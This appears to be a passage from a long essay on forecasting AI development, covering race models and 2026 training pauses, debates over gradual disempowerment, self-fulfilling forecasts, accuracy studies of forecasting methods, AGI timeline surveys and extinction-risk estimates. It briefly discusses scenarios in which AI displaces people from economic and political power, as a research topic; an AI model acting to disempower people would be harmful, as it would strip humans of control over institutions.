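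The pauses may also have been smaller than they looked. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or can check when it begins. Anthropic released new models in September and November, and had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its IPO prospectus. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would partly make up for it. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, so slowing down may have suited it for other reasons.

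A defender of the race model could therefore argue that 2026 fits it quite well, because Anthropic behaved as a leader does in the model. A leader several months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still be in front. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of such a lead.

This defence is plausible, but it was made after the event, when a modeller can explain almost any behaviour by adjusting the payoffs. A fairer test would be what Anthropic does if a rival overtakes it during the delay. The race model predicts that Anthropic will resume training early or weaken its conditions. If it instead extends the delay, as Amodei has said it will if he is not satisfied with its security by January, something other than the size of its lead is restraining it.

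Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, thinks that slowing down American companies is not enough (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. In the model's terms, an agreement between American companies reduces the enmity among some teams but leaves the others racing. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

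### Jedlička's critique of gradual scenarios

Some forecasts of AI risk involve gradual harm rather than a reckless race or a sudden takeover. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, presents a scenario in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks, that build up until society collapses.

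Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios extend existing trends and treat society as a nearly passive audience. They include feedback that makes the harms worse but leave out feedback that would resist them. He lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People who feel threatened by AI organise against it, and people whose jobs depend on it organise in its defence. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.
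- Early choices become hard to reverse, a process known as lock-in. A British law of 1846 settled which width of railway track would become standard, and early decisions about how to train and release AI models could have similarly lasting effects.
- Countries with different institutions adopt AI at different speeds, so people need not lose power everywhere at once.
- Some people become attached to AI companions, while others resist systems that seem to limit their freedom.

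Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of superhuman AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before any such system exists. The resignations, pauses and proposed laws of 2026 are a mild version of such reactions, though they have not yet changed the direction of AI development much.

Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply, because their argument depends on a mechanism as well as on trends. They hold that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a revolt can succeed because soldiers may refuse to fire. If AI can do the work and the policing, strikes and revolts become much less effective, and people may protest and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues call for governance to prevent this outcome, so they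 do not present it as inevitable.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Resistance is most effective while employers and governments still need people, so Jedlička is more likely to be right if people recognise the danger early. If each step looks harmless or profitable, people may organise too late. Evidence that strikes were losing their effect in the most automated industries would support Kulveit and colleagues.

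Jedlička's own account predicts very little, because the same mechanisms can explain loyalty or revolt, faster progress or a halt. He admits that he has not offered a complete predictive model, and leaves later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive. He also allows that the gradual scenarios might hold for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His critique gives good reasons to consider more possible futures, but not to think any particular one is likely.

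### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it helps make it true, and self-defeating if their belief helps make it false. The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling forecasts in 1948, using a bank run as his example. Traffic warnings are often self-defeating, because drivers who hear them take another road.

A self-defeating forecast can look like a mistake. Suppose that without any forecast there would be an 80% chance of a serious AI accident next year, and that each percentage point in a published forecast makes developers careful enough to reduce the chance by half a point. If forecasters publish 80%, the chance falls to 40%. An accurate forecast, x, must allow for its own effect:

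x = 80 − 0.5x, so x ≈ 53%.

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon proved that a published election forecast can stay accurate after voters react to it, provided that their reactions don't jump as the published figure changes. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and nobody has measured this for warnings about AI. A warning is also meant to prevent the accident it forecasts, so someone who publishes an 80% chance of one may be pleased if the forecast fails.

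The belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, but only in some situations. In the two-developer example without a regulator, each developer cuts precautions whatever it expects the other to do, so a forecast of a race is correct but does not cause one. If a regulator penalises a developer that cuts precautions while the other is careful, both may remain careful, but only while each is at least 74% confident that the other will. If a respected forecaster then persuades both that the probability is only 50%, both will cut precautions, and the forecast will seem to have been right even though it helped cause the outcome.

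Restraint between the United States and China may also depend on what each expects of the other. Alberto reports that after Amodei's first essay, China's state-run *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. An American who reads this may conclude that China will never agree to slow down, and a Chinese official who hears that "whoever wins AI wins" may conclude the same about the United States. Each would then have a reason to race even if both preferred an agreement. But one of them might race whatever the other did, and then reassurance would only help it win. Neither government can tell which is true from the other's statements alone. A limited agreement whose terms both could check, like the one on missile defences, would give them better evidence.

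## How accurate each kind of forecast has been

Researchers have checked hundreds of old forecasts against what happened and sorted them by method. Few of these forecasts were about AI, and the methods only partly match laws, trends and typical situations, but the results give some idea of how far to trust each kind of forecast.

### Old forecasts scored by method

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared about 300 technology forecasts. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen, but often not at the forecast time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

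In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of the team, then studied 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and Mullins was able to check 435 of them. A forecast with a single date counted as correct if the date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached that level in about 2005. The forecast looked 28 years ahead, so it counted as correct because the rule allowed an error of 8.4 years.

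| Method | Forecasts checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described without numerical data | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The other 15 forecasts combined several methods or drew on reviews of existing sources.

Each method's forecasts came from only a few documents, so the table is weak evidence that trends are the best method and experts the worst. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Among the forecasts from numerical trends, the success rate was 68% for a NASA report on space and 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst methods in the table, so the subject and the author may matter more than the method.

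Mullins estimated that a random guess would be right 21% of the time and concluded that every method beats it. Her test does not show this for experts, who scored below 21%. It could only detect whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and the experts' shortfall was too small to be significant.

Her results also conflict with the earlier study. About two thirds of the events forecast from numerical trends eventually happened, compared with about a third of those forecast by experts, so the experts were not better at predicting whether an event would happen. She found no decline in accuracy at longer ranges, partly because her scoring rule allows an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year one.

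Accuracy also varied by subject in another set of forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain the difference from their data. A likely reason is the long, steady fall in the cost of computing, which eventually made many applications affordable.

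### Analogies and models of the actors

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who graded Kurzweil) tested the use of past cases in "Structured Analogies for Forecasting" (2007). They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked which of several decisions the parties had made. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, hardly better than the 28% expected from chance.

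Other experts listed similar conflicts from the past, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. Green and Armstrong then used a fixed rule to derive the forecast from these ratings. This raised accuracy to 46%, and to 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one.

Green tested formal models of the actors in 2002. Averaged over six conflicts, game theorists were right 37% of the time and people using unaided judgement 28%. Groups who acted out the parties' roles did best, with decisions that matched the real ones 64% of the time. This supports Popper's view that understanding the situation is the main task, though it also suggests that a theorist who analyses a situation without acting it out can easily leave out something important.

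These experiments are more relevant to some AI questions than others. In the 2007 study, forecasts were most accurate when they came from people with direct experience of similar situations. Someone asking whether two companies will agree to delay a product can find many similar negotiations, and people who took part in them, but nobody has direct experience of machines taking over most research.

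### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and colleagues also summarise a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come.

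Expertise made so little difference because AI forecasting lacks conditions that help experts. They tend to do well when they repeat a task often, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets almost no chance to learn from the result.

Credentials can even mislead. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, who included some of the leading computer scientists of the time, expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Nine years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that such optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth group would have seemed more reliable by any reasonable measure available at the time.

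The database cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. It also contains only predictions that people chose to publish and its compilers could find online. But it shows that for sixty years, experts' predicted dates were not much more informative than anyone else's.

### Surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms

More recent studies systematically survey large groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, collects many of the results. Language models wrote most of its first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

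In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047. But the 2023 respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time needed for economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The 69-year gap is therefore mostly a sign that the researchers had no settled estimate.

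The median forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, has also moved closer, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters use their information well, nobody should be able to guess which way they will revise next, so such a long movement in one direction suggests that the early forecasters reacted too slowly. It could also mean that the later ones overreacted. We can't yet tell which, because AGI as the site defines it has not arrived.

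Some forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can be scored. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) and 80 experts made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. On average, the superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and the experts who studied AI risk gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

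The institute's expert panel has made the same kind of mistake. Its median forecast for the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, was 14%, but AI reached 33%. In 2026 the institute said that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A few surprising benchmark results don't prove that the experts are wrong about everything else. Scores can also rise quickly because developers train AI for the benchmark, even if it doesn't improve as much at useful work.

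Metaculus's median date for AGI moved later for part of this period, from 2031 at the end of 2024 to 2033 in early 2026, and then moved back to October 2032 by July 2026. Metaculus forecasters were pushing AGI back while AI was beating the panel's forecasts on particular tests. Both can be reasonable if forecasters decided that doing well on tests was further from general intelligence than they had thought.

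Different groups also mean different things by AGI. In spring 2026, the institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. For them, AGI meant a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus question requires, among other things, that a system pass a two-hour conversation test and assemble a model car. The 18-year gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence about which one forecasts better.

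### Why nobody can rank the methods yet

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, wanted to know how much to rely on long-range forecasts. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser was disappointed by how little we can learn from past forecasts, and explains why in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Depending on the definition, a chess computer might qualify, or perhaps no machine built by then would. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and hardly anyone planned to check the results.

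Muehlhauser also points out that a success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. For example, anyone could correctly predict that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as the answers of ordinary educated people or a straight line drawn through past data. He did not find the random-guess baselines of Mullins or Fye and colleagues convincing.

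Selection makes accuracy even harder to judge. People remember the forecasts that proved brilliant or ridiculous, and authors choose examples that support their view of forecasting. Forecasters also tend to extend trends when they have a long series of figures and turn to experts when they don't, so trends may look more accurate partly because forecasters use them on easier problems.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these faults by asking experts precise questions and recording their probabilities. Most of his early results covered five years or less, but in 2023 he and his colleagues published results for forecasts of slow political changes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

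No published study appears to have tested laws, trends and analogies on the same set of AI questions. The closest evidence comes from tests of Moore's and Wright's laws on past data, which compared rules for extending trends with one another. A proper test might give three teams the same hundred questions about test scores, prices, adoption, legislation and accidents over the next five years. Each team would give probabilities using only one form of forecast, and a fourth would answer without any method. Until someone runs such a test, the rankings of methods in older studies are a weak guide to forecasting AI.

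### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

The problem is greatest for estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024) that such an estimate needs one of three foundations, and that all three are missing.

An inductive estimate uses the frequency of similar events, as an insurer does for car accidents. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI for anyone to calculate a frequency. A deductive estimate uses a theory, as astronomers do when they calculate the danger from asteroids using their numbers, sizes and orbits. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Inductive and deductive estimates correspond roughly to forecasts from reference classes and laws, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not use this division.

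Subjective estimates rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard them as feelings expressed in numbers. In the persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

A forecaster's record on other questions can't easily settle the matter, because such small probabilities take a long time to test. Suppose twenty independent questions about similarly unlikely events come due. If each event has a 0.38% chance of happening, there is a 93% chance that none happens. If each has a 3% chance, there is still a 54% chance that none happens. Both groups would probably look right, although one estimate is about eight times the other.

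A few months earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had defended giving probabilities for one-off events in "In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities". He argued that people can express a judgement more clearly with a number than with a word such as "unlikely", and that giving a number doesn't imply they have any particular amount of evidence. For example, a person can reasonably give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin that they know is biased but not in which direction. He also pointed out that good forecasters have shown they can give sensible probabilities for elections and wars, although each happens only once.

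This is a good defence of using numbers at all, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that success in forecasting elections does not show that anyone can distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. The institute's later check of the tournament supports them, since it found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their beliefs about extinction.

The defender's best remaining point is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very low or nothing would help. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is sound advice for cheap precautions, such as better security at AI companies, where the difference between an estimate of 0.4% and one of 3% may not matter. The difference could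 matter a great deal for an expensive precaution, such as a long halt to AI development, and in that case governments would still need an estimate.

### Combining forecasts

When no method is clearly best, using several seems sensible. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing many imperfect signals instead of looking for a single decisive one. They also find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power.

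How much more convincing depends on whether the methods make separate mistakes. If n forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose four methods each have a typical error of ten years. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the methods cuts the error to five years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging cuts it only to 8.8 years. The real correlation may well be high, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers read the same papers and react to the same new systems.

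Investment shows the same problem. Technology companies' spending on AI, now hundreds of billions of dollars a year, can be read as a forecast, but Sarma and colleagues note that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so the two aren't independent. A company may also invest because it fears losing to a rival, regardless of when it privately expects advanced AI to arrive.

Averaging can also produce a date that nobody believes in. Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters partly by what they think AI needs. One group expects larger versions of current systems to be enough, perhaps by about 2030. Among those who think a new approach is needed, the most sceptical expect AGI in the 2050s or later. The average of 2029 and 2055 is 2042, which would be too late for the first group's plans and too early for the second's. It is more useful to ask what evidence would change one group's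 mind, such as whether larger models do better on unfamiliar problems.

### Scenarios instead of a single date

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, much as military planners do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government could work out what it would do if AI systems automated most research by 2029, and if progress stalled.

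They suggest choosing in advance the events that would trigger a review of the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads is not directly comparable to the second threshold, but an agreed measure of this kind would make that trigger usable.

A scenario can also include the effects of a decision. Being told that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a new law would lower that chance to 10%. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies, which amounts to Popper's conditional prediction.

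The main objection to detailed scenarios is that they seem more likely than they are. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance. Readers tend to notice that each step is plausible but overlook how quickly the combined probability falls.

Professional forecasters also sometimes judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension was. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the suspension, but its average estimate was about three times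 as high. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

Planners can reduce the danger by writing several scenarios with different endings and putting probabilities on the main steps. They can also include statements that others can check. AI 2027 did this and later graded its own predictions for 2025. Planners who use scenarios still have to estimate probabilities, because a government can prepare thoroughly for only a few possible futures, and even leaving one off the list is a judgement about how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
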